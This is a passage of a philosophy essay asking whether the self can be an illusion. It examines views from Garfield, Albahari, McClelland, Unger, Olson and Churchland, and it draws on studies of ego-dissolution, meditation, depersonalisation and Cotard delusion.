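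Zahavi's recent work suggests why he thinks so. According to the University of Copenhagen (2025), he argues that people belong to a "we" only if they in some way endorse their own membership. Strangers with the same blood type are a group but not a "we". To endorse something, a person needs a point of view. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of his 2025 book *Being We* describes the minimal self that he thinks this requires as an embodied unity that extends through time and makes experience belong to "one who" thinks, feels and imagines.

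Garfield's book offers a basis for an answer. Garfield says that people who respect one another recognise each other as persons, with roles and commitments in a world they share. He also accepts the developmental psychologist Vasudevi Reddy's view, as Thompson reports it, that first-person and second-person awareness emerge together. A child would then learn to think of herself as "me" partly through dealing with people who treat her as "you", so no finished self would have to exist first.

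That explains how a person can be a "you", but Garfield goes too far when he adds that people who recognize one another in this way are not recognizing one another's subjectivity. A banknote has no point of view, which is the obvious reason nobody says "you" to one and expects an answer.

Garfield rejects Zahavi's for-me-ness because, if all experiences have it, it can't distinguish his own from anyone else's. Thompson replies that Zahavi uses it to distinguish the way Ann's toothache is present to Ann from the way it is present to a neighbour who sees her wince. This is a good reply, but Garfield could accept it without giving up much. The experiential self that Zahavi defends is only a character of experience, and a character of experience could not come to have Usain Bolt's body. So even if every "you" needs a self of Zahavi's kind, Ann can still be wrong about having the kind that Garfield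 denies.

### Albahari's witness

Albahari concedes more to the objector than Garfield does, because she thinks that a single awareness does observe Ann's thoughts and perceptions. In *Witness-Consciousness* (2009), she defines this awareness as one that has a feel of its own and is not tied to any particular sense or way of thinking. When Ann hears the kettle, smells toast and remembers a dentist's appointment, the experiences differ, but each involves the same plain registering of what appears. Ann can't observe this registering the way she observes the toast, just as a torch can't shine on itself. This awareness, or witness, is what the experiences appear to, so it also differs from for-me-ness, which is a feature of the experiences.

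Albahari argues in *Analytical Buddhism* (2006) that this awareness is real and is one of two sources, or tiers, of the illusion of self. The other is a stream of thoughts, emotions and perceptions driven by desire. Together they create the impression of a separate, conscious self that produces the thoughts, when in fact the thoughts help to produce that impression.

Albahari (2011) argues in *Nirvana and Ownerless Consciousness* that the thoughts add a boundary. In her example, an ice-dancing champion sees the white ice and hears the crowd cheering, and the awareness of both is real and unified. When the dancer feels proud, she also seems to herself to be one particular thing, separate from the rest of the world, that won the medal and could have chosen to act otherwise. The self is supposed to exist before the thoughts, not to be made by them. So if thoughts and emotions construct even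 one of its essential features, Albahari argues, no such self exists. Hume and James thought the self's unity was constructed, whereas Albahari thinks the unity is real and the boundary is constructed.

This awareness might itself count as a self, since it has most of the features a self is supposed to have. It is single, it lasts at least from one waking moment to the next, and it is distinct from the experiences it observes. Albahari answers that it is only a point of view. It has no identity, starts no actions, and doesn't take anything to be its own. When people are proud or afraid of death, their pride and fear are not about a point of view, so she has a good reason to use the word "self" for something more. But Shankara's school, from which she borrows the idea of a witness, calls a very similar awareness the Self, and an objector who could prove that this awareness exists would have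 proved most of what they wanted to.

Albahari argues that consciousness is unbroken from one waking moment to the next. Her argument starts from nirvana, the state in which, according to Buddhists, people see directly that there is no self. Suppose that consciousness is really a chain of separate moments. To see this directly, a meditator would have to notice one moment of observing end and another begin. No moment can observe its own coming and going, so a later moment would have to detect the change. But it could detect only a change in what the earlier moments observed, for example from the green of an apple to its taste, because the observing itself would be the same each time. So consciousness would seem unbroken even to an enlightened person. Since Albahari holds that the experience of the enlightened is authoritative about the mind, she concludes that consciousness really is unbroken.

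The conclusion depends on this last assumption. Without it, the first part of the argument works against her. If a chain of moments and an unbroken awareness would seem exactly alike, the fact that awareness seems unbroken isn't evidence for either. (Her opponents include philosophers who think that each experience is aware of itself, and she has a separate argument against them.)

Even if the witness exists, it may not be the one who is deceived. It only registers what appears, while the champion's conviction that she is a separate someone consists of thoughts, feelings and tendencies to act. The witness might register a false appearance of a self, but the false belief would still be the champion's. If Panaïoti is right that the mistake is only a delusion, the witness only observes it.

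### The brain as a badly misperceived self

McClelland argues against philosophers who say that selves are merely virtual, like the self that Bayne compares to Poirot. These philosophers point out that our representations of the self are wrong in many ways. McClelland replies that this doesn't show that there is no self, because people might systematically misrepresent a real one. When people thought the sun was a god who drove across the sky, they were wrong about nearly everything about it, but it still existed.

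McClelland also argues that the real self is the more likely alternative. Something must bear the misrepresentations, and those who believe in virtual selves usually say that it is the brain. He thinks that, other things being equal, we should regard whatever bears them as the self, even if it differs dramatically from what people take the self to be. If he is right, the selfhood premise is true, because whatever is deceived about the self bears the misrepresentation and is therefore the self.

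But there must be some limit to how wrong people can be. If villagers believe a witch is knocking on their walls at night, and the knocking turns out to come from a loose shutter, nobody concludes that the witch exists and is a shutter. Whether the brain is more like the sun or the shutter depends on how much of the self's description it fits. The table below compares Ann's brain with Ann herself on features that Albahari and Garfield say people attribute to the self.

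| Supposed feature of the self | Ann's brain | Ann, the human being |
|---|---|---|
| Has her experiences | Perhaps, or else she has them by means of it | Yes |
| Starts her actions | Partly | Yes |
| Is someone in particular, who can be proud or ashamed | Doubtful | Yes |
| Lasts through her life | Nearly | Yes |
| Is not made out of her thoughts | Yes | Yes |
| Is inside her | Yes | No |
| Has no parts | No | No |
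| Never changes | No | No |
| Could change both body and mind and remain itself | No | No |
| Can never be an object of observation | No, a surgeon can look at it | No |

The brain clearly lacks four of the ten features and has several others only in part. It is still a better candidate for the self than the shutter was for the witch, because it does much of what people expect a self to do. But Ann fits the description at least as well, except that she is not inside herself. She also bears the misrepresentation, at least in the sense that she is the one who believes in an inner owner and worries about it. So by McClelland's rule, the brain is no better a candidate than the human being. If the self is the human being, the conclusion is that human beings exist, which Garfield never denied.

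Ann's brain is more directly responsible for the mistake than her feet are, and someone could argue from this that the brain is what makes the mistake. But the part responsible for something need not be what does it, just as a runner wins a race even though her legs do most of the work.

Philosophers often distinguish a "personal level" of conscious experience and reasoning from a "subpersonal level" of mindless mechanism, and on that view it may be confused to say that a brain is deceived. *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* argues that cognitive science, taken at face value, is not committed to any distinctive level at which persons or selves appear. This weakens the objection to calling a brain deceived, but it doesn't support the existence of a self in a separate realm either.

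### Why the thinker seems to be something more

The four features in the table that Ann and her brain both lack are the ones that make the self seem mysterious. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a child who asks "Who or what am I?" even though he knows his surname, age, nationality and place in his school class. The child still feels that "I" stands for something else in the background.

In *Lit From Within*, the philosopher Léa Salje explains this feeling by two facts about first-person thought. When Ann thinks "I am late", she is in a position to know, just by thinking it and without looking around or inferring anything, that the one she is thinking about exists. She can't learn in this way that the library exists, and nobody else in the room can learn in this way that Ann does. But the thought gives her no special knowledge of what she is, such as whether she is an immaterial soul,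 an animal or a brief stage in a person's life, or whether her fingernails are part of her.

Salje compares this to seeing an object in perfect conditions and being unable to say anything about what it is like. She proposes that people find it uncomfortable to be so well placed and learn so little, and that they relieve the discomfort by taking the self to be unknowable by nature. She relies on the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which conflicting thoughts cause discomfort that people try to reduce.

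These thoughts don't obviously fit badly together. A woman can be certain that a parcel has arrived without knowing what is in it, and she doesn't conclude that nobody could find out. Salje could reply that we have a kind of access to ourselves that we don't have to parcels, so ignorance about ourselves is more surprising. That may be true, but it is a claim about psychology, and reflecting on the word "I" can't establish it.

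Even without the discomfort, the two facts help explain why the selfhood premise is tempting. Someone who is certain that she exists, but whose certainty doesn't cover what she is, can easily suppose she has discovered a special kind of thing. But the thinker of "I am late" may be an ordinary woman. If she takes herself to be something outside the ordinary world, she is the one who is wrong, and the special thing need not exist.

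Salje says her explanation wouldn't prove that the impression of a mysterious self is false. The impression could be true by luck, even if it arose only from the way people think about themselves. Similarly, a patient with severe jaundice might see a white wall as white because unusual lighting cancelled the yellow. But the impression would not be evidence that the self is mysterious, just as the patient's experience is poor evidence of the wall's color.

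### How much of the dispute is about a word

Olson thinks that philosophers should stop talking about selves, partly because they have no agreed examples of one. "Self" is hard to define, but so is "mind", and everyone still agrees that beliefs and dreams are mental and that earthquakes are not. Olson lists eight accounts of what a self is, including an unchanging substance, the inner subject of experience, the person, an unconscious mechanism that unifies consciousness, and whatever someone values above all else. On that last account, Mary's self might be her brother. Nothing could fit all eight accounts, and Olson denies that they are attempts to describe one thing.

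Olson uses an example from Strawson to show how the word "self" causes trouble. Strawson once called his short-lived subjects "selves" and compared them to pearls on a string. If each person is identical with a self, Olson argues, then Strawson's article was written by a vast number of selves, none of which lasted long enough to write a whole sentence. He doubts that Strawson would have reached this view by asking "What sort of thing am I?" Strawson can reply that "subject" may also refer to the whole human being, who wrote the article. But then he is no longer saying how long *people* last, which is what Olson wanted to know.

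We can treat the selfhood premise the same way. If "self" means a subject of experience, the premise is trivially true, since it means only that a deceived subject is a subject. If "self" means a person, the premise is true of Ann, though perhaps not of the cat. If it means whatever bears the misrepresentation, the premise is true by definition. None of these readings conflicts with Garfield's or Albahari's view. The premise conflicts with their views only if it means that a deceived subject must be a separate inner owner, and the fact that somebody is deceived does not support that claim.

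Some of the disagreement among philosophers disappears in the same way. Thompson complains that Garfield reserves "self" for the core of our being and then criticises phenomenologists who use the word for something else. Garfield denies that there is a thing that has a body and a mind and could exchange them for others. Zahavi believes that experience has a first-personal character, and McClelland believes that misrepresentations have a bearer. A person could consistently agree with all three.

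But other disagreements remain even when nobody uses the word "self". Albahari thinks something observes Ann's thoughts and is not itself made of thoughts or experiences, while Hume thought there were only the perceptions. Thompson thinks an animal is one thing whatever people say, while Garfield thinks a person's unity depends on convention. Olson himself accepts that there are real questions about what would happen if surgeons swapped the brains of Ann and her identical twin. We can ask which of the resulting people, if either, would be Ann, but asking whether the twins have swapped "selves" means nothing until someone explains the term.

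If most people ordinarily take themselves to be only human beings, they are not under the illusion that Garfield describes. Albahari insists that nearly everyone unquestioningly assumes they are a bounded owner, and Garfield offers his exercise with Bolt's body as proof. Thompson says that Garfield would instead need an independently tested psychological theory of how people habitually experience themselves.

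## Denying one's own existence and reporting experiences without a self

Garfield can say "I have no self" without contradicting himself, because he thinks that "I" refers to a person and he believes in persons. But some philosophers have denied that they exist at all, and some people with no theory to defend have reported, after a drug experience or a long meditation, that for a while there was no "I". Both statements seem to refute themselves, since someone has to exist to make the denial or remember the experience.

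### Saying it and its being true

"Some triangles have four sides" contradicts itself no matter who says it, but "I do not exist" describes something that could have been the case. If Ann's parents had never met, for example, she would not have existed. Her neighbour can say "Ann does not exist" and be wrong without contradicting himself. Only Ann's own denial makes itself false, because she must exist to say anything. Similarly, a child who shouts "I'm not making a sound!" describes a possible situation but prevents it by shouting.

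So what Ann says conflicts with the fact that she is saying it, and this conflict depends on timing. She could leave a letter that reads "I no longer exist", to be opened after her funeral. If death is the end of her, the sentence will be true when her family reads it.

Anyone who denies her own present existence is therefore wrong. This argument applies Augustine's "if I am deceived, I am" to this mistake, and like his, it proves only that there is a speaker. Saying "I have no self" is self-defeating only if a speaker must be a self, which is the selfhood premise again. Denying the self may sound absurd to many people because they hear it as "I do not exist".

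### Unger, cell by cell

The American philosopher Peter Unger argued in *Why There Are No People* (1979) that he literally did not exist. He began with an invented word. Suppose a teacher holds up an oddly shaped object and calls it a "nacknick". She explains that anything minutely different in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, but that many things differ too much to be nacknicks. Now imagine a billion objects in a row, each minutely different from the one before, with the teacher's object at one end and something that is plainly not a nacknick at the other. By the first rule, every object in the row is a nacknick, including the last, which contradicts the second rule. Unger concluded that nothing can be a nacknick, just as nothing can be a perfectly square triangle.

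Unger thought that "person" follows the same rules, although nobody states them. If a surgeon removes one of Ann's cells and supplies whatever machinery the others need to keep working, a person is still there. The same is true of each cell removed after that. The surgeon eventually leaves only a brain in a vat, then half a brain, then a sixteenth, and finally three cells. By the rule there is still a person, but everyone agrees that three cells are too few. Supposing that there was a person at the start leads to a contradiction, so there never was one. Unger would be a person if he existed, so he concluded that "there is no me". He added that removing cells from Peter Unger gives the same result directly.

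Most people will want to reject the premise that one cell never makes the difference. Unger replied, in the case of stones, that anyone who rejects it must accept that some stone made of many billions of atoms would cease to exist if it lost any one of them, which is hard to believe. One could say instead that for part of the process there is no fact about whether a stone is still there, but Unger insisted that a word either applies to a thing or does not.

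Peter Unger's conclusion is harder to believe than either alternative, though. Grim observes in *Taking Sorites Arguments Seriously* that we might do well enough without heaps and baldness, but the same reasoning also rules out the existence of tables and people, including Unger.

Even if the argument works, its conclusion is about words. Unger pointed out that people could agree to call sweet yellow tomatoes "perfectly square triangles". The tomatoes would still exist, even though nothing can be a perfectly square triangle. Likewise, if "person" and "Peter Unger" are inconsistent expressions, nothing fits them, but something could still have been sitting in his chair while he wrote the paper. He would answer that "entity with a capacity for thought" is inconsistent too, so whatever was in the chair was not a thinker either.

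Unger's argument also differs from the usual case against the self, because it would rule out persons even in a world where everyone was an unchanging soul. Unger imagined bodiless beings who never change, can't be divided, and use our word "person". A philosopher among them could imagine removing cells from the inhabitants of a world like ours, and work out that "person" is inconsistent and that he is therefore not a person himself. This philosopher closely resembles the inner owner Ann believes in.

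### Going round in circles

Unger saw the objection that if nothing can think, nobody can understand or accept his argument, so thinking beings seem to exist after all. But then, he wrote, the argument starts again and shows that they don't, so "the reasoning goes around and around".

Unger didn't think this paradox counted against him. He imagined a society that explicitly teaches the rules for using "stone" and "person", where a critic points out that the rules are inconsistent. Unger argued that opponents who reply only that the critic must be a person to say so show very little philosophical sense, because the rules are still inconsistent, whatever that implies about the critic. Anyone who attacks a whole system of thought has to use its terms, so Unger took the paradox as a sign of how much his criticism covered.

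He was right that pointing to a paradox doesn't make an inconsistent rule consistent. But his opponents can also ask whether they have better reason to believe that someone is reasoning or that no single cell ever matters, and most of them will be surer that someone is reasoning.

Unger's argument offers little help to someone who calls the self an illusion. "False belief" is presumably as vague as "person", since a state of Ann's brain doesn't stop being a belief because one cell fails. If Unger's reasoning is sound, then neither Ann nor her false belief exists. That leaves no illusion at all, rather than an illusion without a holder, so the error premise fails.

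### Olson on the view that we are nothing

Olson wanted philosophers to stop talking about selves, but he didn't conclude that there are no people. In *What are we?* (2007), he does treat nihilism, the view that we don't exist, as a serious answer to the title question. He asks what sort of beings think our thoughts and perform our actions, and the nihilist answers that no beings do.

According to *Moi moi moi* (Charrier, 2017), a review of the French edition, Olson narrows the accounts of what we are to three. He prefers the view that we are animals. Another is that we are made up of parts spread out in time, as our bodies are spread out in space. The third is nihilism, the view that we do not exist, which has the advantage of removing the puzzles about our nature.

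The nihilist also has an answer to the charge of self-refutation. Her opponent says that anyone who believes in their own existence must be right. She replies that starting from "I believe something" already assumes an "I", and that he should start from "there is thinking", as in the argument usually credited to Lichtenberg. Like that argument, her answer may show that the opponent hasn't proved his case, but it doesn't support her own view. Charrier reports that Olson finds nihilism unclear and unattractive.

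Olson does reject one bad argument against it. Perhaps nobody could consistently deny that she exists without going mad. He replies that this is no evidence that we exist, just as it would be no evidence of free will if people couldn't consistently deny having that. "Why should the truth be believable?" he asks. The true account of what we are might be one that drives people insane. He also suggests that nihilism might make us less selfish, because nobody would have interests to put above anyone else's, and that we might find this liberating. (It is hard to say who would be liberated.)

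Olson's reply about what people can bear to believe is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection that an illusion requires someone to be mistaken.

### Believing that there are no beliefs

The philosopher Paul Churchland has faced a similar charge. He argued that beliefs and desires belong to an everyday theory of the mind, that the theory is probably false, and that neuroscience will replace it. If he is right, there are no beliefs. Baker, who asked Metzinger "Who is doing the confusing?", objected in her 1987 book *Saving Belief* that this view is self-defeating. If it is true, no one can believe it, and it is hard to see how anyone could sincerely assert it or have reasons for it.

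In a 1981 paper, Churchland had already compared such objections to a defence of vital spirit, the ingredient that some people once thought made things alive. A defender of vital spirit might say that anyone who denies that it exists has none, so he must be dead and his words meaningless. The defender has assumed that living things need vital spirit. In Churchland's view, those who accuse him of refuting himself likewise assume that meaningful assertion needs beliefs, which is part of the theory he is attacking.

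Someone who denies only selves can likewise reply that the objector assumes the point in dispute. She denies that there are inner owners, and the objector replies that her mistake, if she is mistaken, must have one. She can also say that a human being makes the mistake. We know that human beings get things wrong, just as we know that the man who denies vital spirit is alive because he breathes and argues. Churchland can't yet say what takes the place of belief and has to leave that to a future science.

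The comparison is much less helpful to a nihilist who says "I do not exist", because she has to deny that there is a speaker, while Churchland denies only that there are beliefs. If she suggests that something else might be speaking, such as a brain or an animal, we can answer that "I" refers to that thing.

Another difference is that Churchland can say there are no beliefs without adding that people are under an illusion about them, while anyone who calls the self an illusion is committed to the error premise. If they agree with Churchland that there are no beliefs, they can't say that the error is a belief.

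### How to remember having no self

Oakley (2026), in *Where Mysticism Meets Metaphyscis*, quotes the writer Arthur Koestler's account of an experience he had as a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War. He was floating on his back in a river of peace, until "there was no river and no I". Koestler insisted that he was describing a concrete experience. Elyn Saks, an American law professor who has schizophrenia, describes something more frightening in her memoir. While she was with her father, who noticed nothing, her mind felt like a sand castle with the sand sliding away, and there was no longer a centre from which she could take things in.

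Metzinger doubts that such reports can be taken at face value. In *Being No One* he asks how anyone could coherently report a selfless state from autobiographical memory. By reporting it, he says, "you deny something that is presupposed by what you are currently doing." The philosopher Rocco Gennaro similarly argues that people couldn't later remember these episodes unless they had experienced them as their own.

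Suppose Ann says after a retreat, "There was the sound of rain, and there was no I." She isn't denying that she exists now, so her statement differs from "I do not exist". She can also accept that she existed then, since the other people in the room could see her. The difficulty is that Ann apparently needs to represent herself to remember the rain as something that happened to her. If representing herself always comes with a feeling of being a self, and there is only one such feeling, she couldn't have stored the memory as her own while the feeling was absent.

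The easiest way to resolve the paradox is to deny that representing oneself always comes with a feeling. Ann's brain may have kept track of whose ears were hearing the rain even though she did not feel like anyone in particular. She existed and heard the rain, but lacked a sense of self. This is no more paradoxical than someone saying she was so absorbed in a film that she forgot she was in a cinema.

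Or there may be several feelings of self. Ann might stop feeling that she produces her thoughts but still feel that she has a body, and the second feeling could be enough to make the memory hers. This view fits cases in which only part of the sense of self is missing. It fits Saks's account less well, because she wrote of losing *the* centre. We would also still have to explain why the feelings ordinarily seem to be about one thing.

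The sense of self may also expand instead of vanishing. If everything Ann experienced seemed to be part of her, she would no longer notice a boundary between herself and the rain. "There was no I" and "I was everything" would then be two attempts to describe the same state. If she was attending to the rain as the boundary faded, she might look for her familiar self afterwards, fail to find it, and conclude that it had gone.

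Finally, there may never have been a feeling of self to lose. Jean-Paul Sartre thought that when he ran after a streetcar, there was consciousness of the streetcar and no "I". If all experience is like that, Ann's retreat changed only her opinion about her experience. But then it is puzzling that people find these episodes so unusual. One could reply that people are startled to discover they were wrong about something so familiar.

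Someone might instead say that Ann had no sense of self at all, that nothing in her represented herself, and that she assigned the memory to herself later. People do acquire memories this way, as Devadatta did with the birthday candles. His memory was false, but Ann's could be true because she knows she can recall only her own experiences.

If recalling an experience can add an "I" to the memory, forgetting can also remove one. Ann can't compare her memory with the original experience to find out which happened. So a report that the self was totally absent might be true, but we couldn't tell from the report alone.

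### Questionnaires and clinics

To measure these changes, the psychiatrist Matthew Nour and colleagues (2016), in *Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics*, tested an eight-item questionnaire on which people rate statements such as "I lost all sense of ego". They recruited 691 people online, who described 1,828 past experiences with psychedelic drugs, cocaine or alcohol. People who had taken larger doses of psychedelics tended to report more ego-dissolution, but there was no such pattern for alcohol or cocaine. Cocaine was associated with the opposite effect, increased self-assurance.

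This makes it unlikely that people say their self dissolved whenever they take a strong drug. But the participants chose to take part, estimated their own doses and answered from memory. The questionnaire also can't distinguish a self that vanished from one that expanded, because one of its eight items is about feeling at one with the universe. The total score correlated closely with a separate measure of feeling united with one's surroundings, as we would expect if many participants had felt larger rather than absent.

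Some meditators whom the neuroscientist Aviva Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues studied also said that their bodies seemed to take up more space, or that they could barely feel where their bodies ended.

Metzinger and Alex Gamma (2021) ran a larger survey of meditators, *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience Questionnaire*. They asked 92 questions about experiences of "pure awareness" and received 3,627 responses, of which 1,403 were usable. They found twelve groups of answers that tended to go together, including two they called "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness" and "Witness Consciousness".

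Experienced meditators describe a kind of awareness that doesn't seem to involve an ego. The survey doesn't show how common this is, because it was addressed to meditators and its questions were about this sort of experience. Many of the respondents practised in Buddhist traditions, which teach people what to expect, so Metzinger's own warning that reports about the innermost self reflect people's theories applies here too.

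Some people lose part of the sense of self without wanting to. In depersonalisation, a person feels detached from her thoughts, feelings or body, as if she were watching someone else live her life. Dawn Baker and colleagues (2003), in *Depersonalisation Disorder*, described 204 patients at a specialist clinic in London. The condition began at about age 23 on average and usually persisted. Patients with worse symptoms tended to be more anxious and depressed.

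These patients usually know that the feeling is only a feeling, so they say "as if" when they describe it. It also distresses them, and a patient who misses the way she used to feel must still take the loss to be hers. Schmidt argues that depersonalisation is a change in the feeling of being oneself, not a loss of self. This fits the patients' distress better than a total loss would, though patients could also be distressed after an episode in which the feeling of being oneself disappeared completely for a time.

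Some people with the Cotard delusion literally believe that they do not exist. The delusion is named after Jules Cotard, a French neurologist who in 1880 described a 43-year-old woman who said she had no brain, nerves, chest or stomach. She also thought she would live for ever. Germán Berrios and Rogelio Luque (1995), in *Cotard's Syndrome*, analysed 100 published cases. Of these patients, 86 per cent denied having a body or parts of one, 69 per cent denied existing, 89 per cent were depressed and 55 per cent believed they were immortal. The figures may not hold for all patients, since doctors are more likely to publish striking cases.

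If some of these patients mean what they say, a person can believe "I do not exist". The belief must be false, since a person has to exist to hold it, but that doesn't stop anyone from believing it. The patients' words don't describe an experience that belongs to nobody, however. Someone who says she has no stomach and can never die still takes these things to be true of herself. The patients' belief is a reason to treat them, and nobody takes it as evidence that they don't exist.

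### Whether anyone was there

Together, the reports make it very likely that the sense of self can change a great deal, and that a person can lose much of it while awake and having experiences. That is a problem for the view that all experience includes a sense of being a bounded, lasting someone. It is less of a problem for Zahavi, because his minimal self is only the way experiences are present to whoever has them, and Koestler's river presumably still felt like something to him when it no longer felt like his own.

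Oakley makes a similar argument in her Colorado State University master's thesis, which quotes him. She argues against Albahari's more recent view that there is a single cosmic consciousness without a subject or point of view. (Albahari's earlier account of witness-consciousness did include a point of view.) Albahari supports the new view with mystical experiences in which everything seems to be one. Oakley replies that these experiences entail "minimal subjectivity", so they can't be examples of consciousness without a subject. She draws on an account by the philosopher Matthew MacKenzie to consider whether such an experience feels like anything, whether it has a weak first-person perspective, whether something is presented in it, and whether the person can attend to it.

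Some of the accounts she quotes support her on the first of these. The Victorian writer J. A. Symonds described losing space, time, sensation and everything that makes up "what we are pleased to call our Self". He wrote that as these disappeared, "the sense of an underlying or essential consciousness acquired intensity". If his description is accurate, there was something it was like to have the experience, and that is enough for there to be a subject in Strawson's undemanding sense of the word.

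But on that use every felt experience has a subject, so the details of Symonds's account add nothing to the argument. If Albahari uses "subject" to mean something with a boundary or a particular perspective, she can accept that the experience felt like something and still say that it had no subject. Symonds could describe the experience later because it had left some trace in him, but a trace can survive whether or not he was aware of himself at the time, so his memory doesn't show which view is right.

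Such a report is like a holiday photograph in which the photographer doesn't appear. She may have been standing behind the camera, or the camera may have had a timer, and we can't tell which from the picture. Similarly, if Ann remembers the rain but no "I", everything she remembers fits two explanations. A subject may have heard the rain without being aware of itself, or there may have been only the hearing, as someone who already thinks that experiences need no subject will say.

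The retreat would not have to change Ann's mind about her inner owner either. She could say afterwards, without contradicting her memory of the rain, that the owner had been there the whole time and had only stopped noticing itself, as it does every night when she falls asleep.
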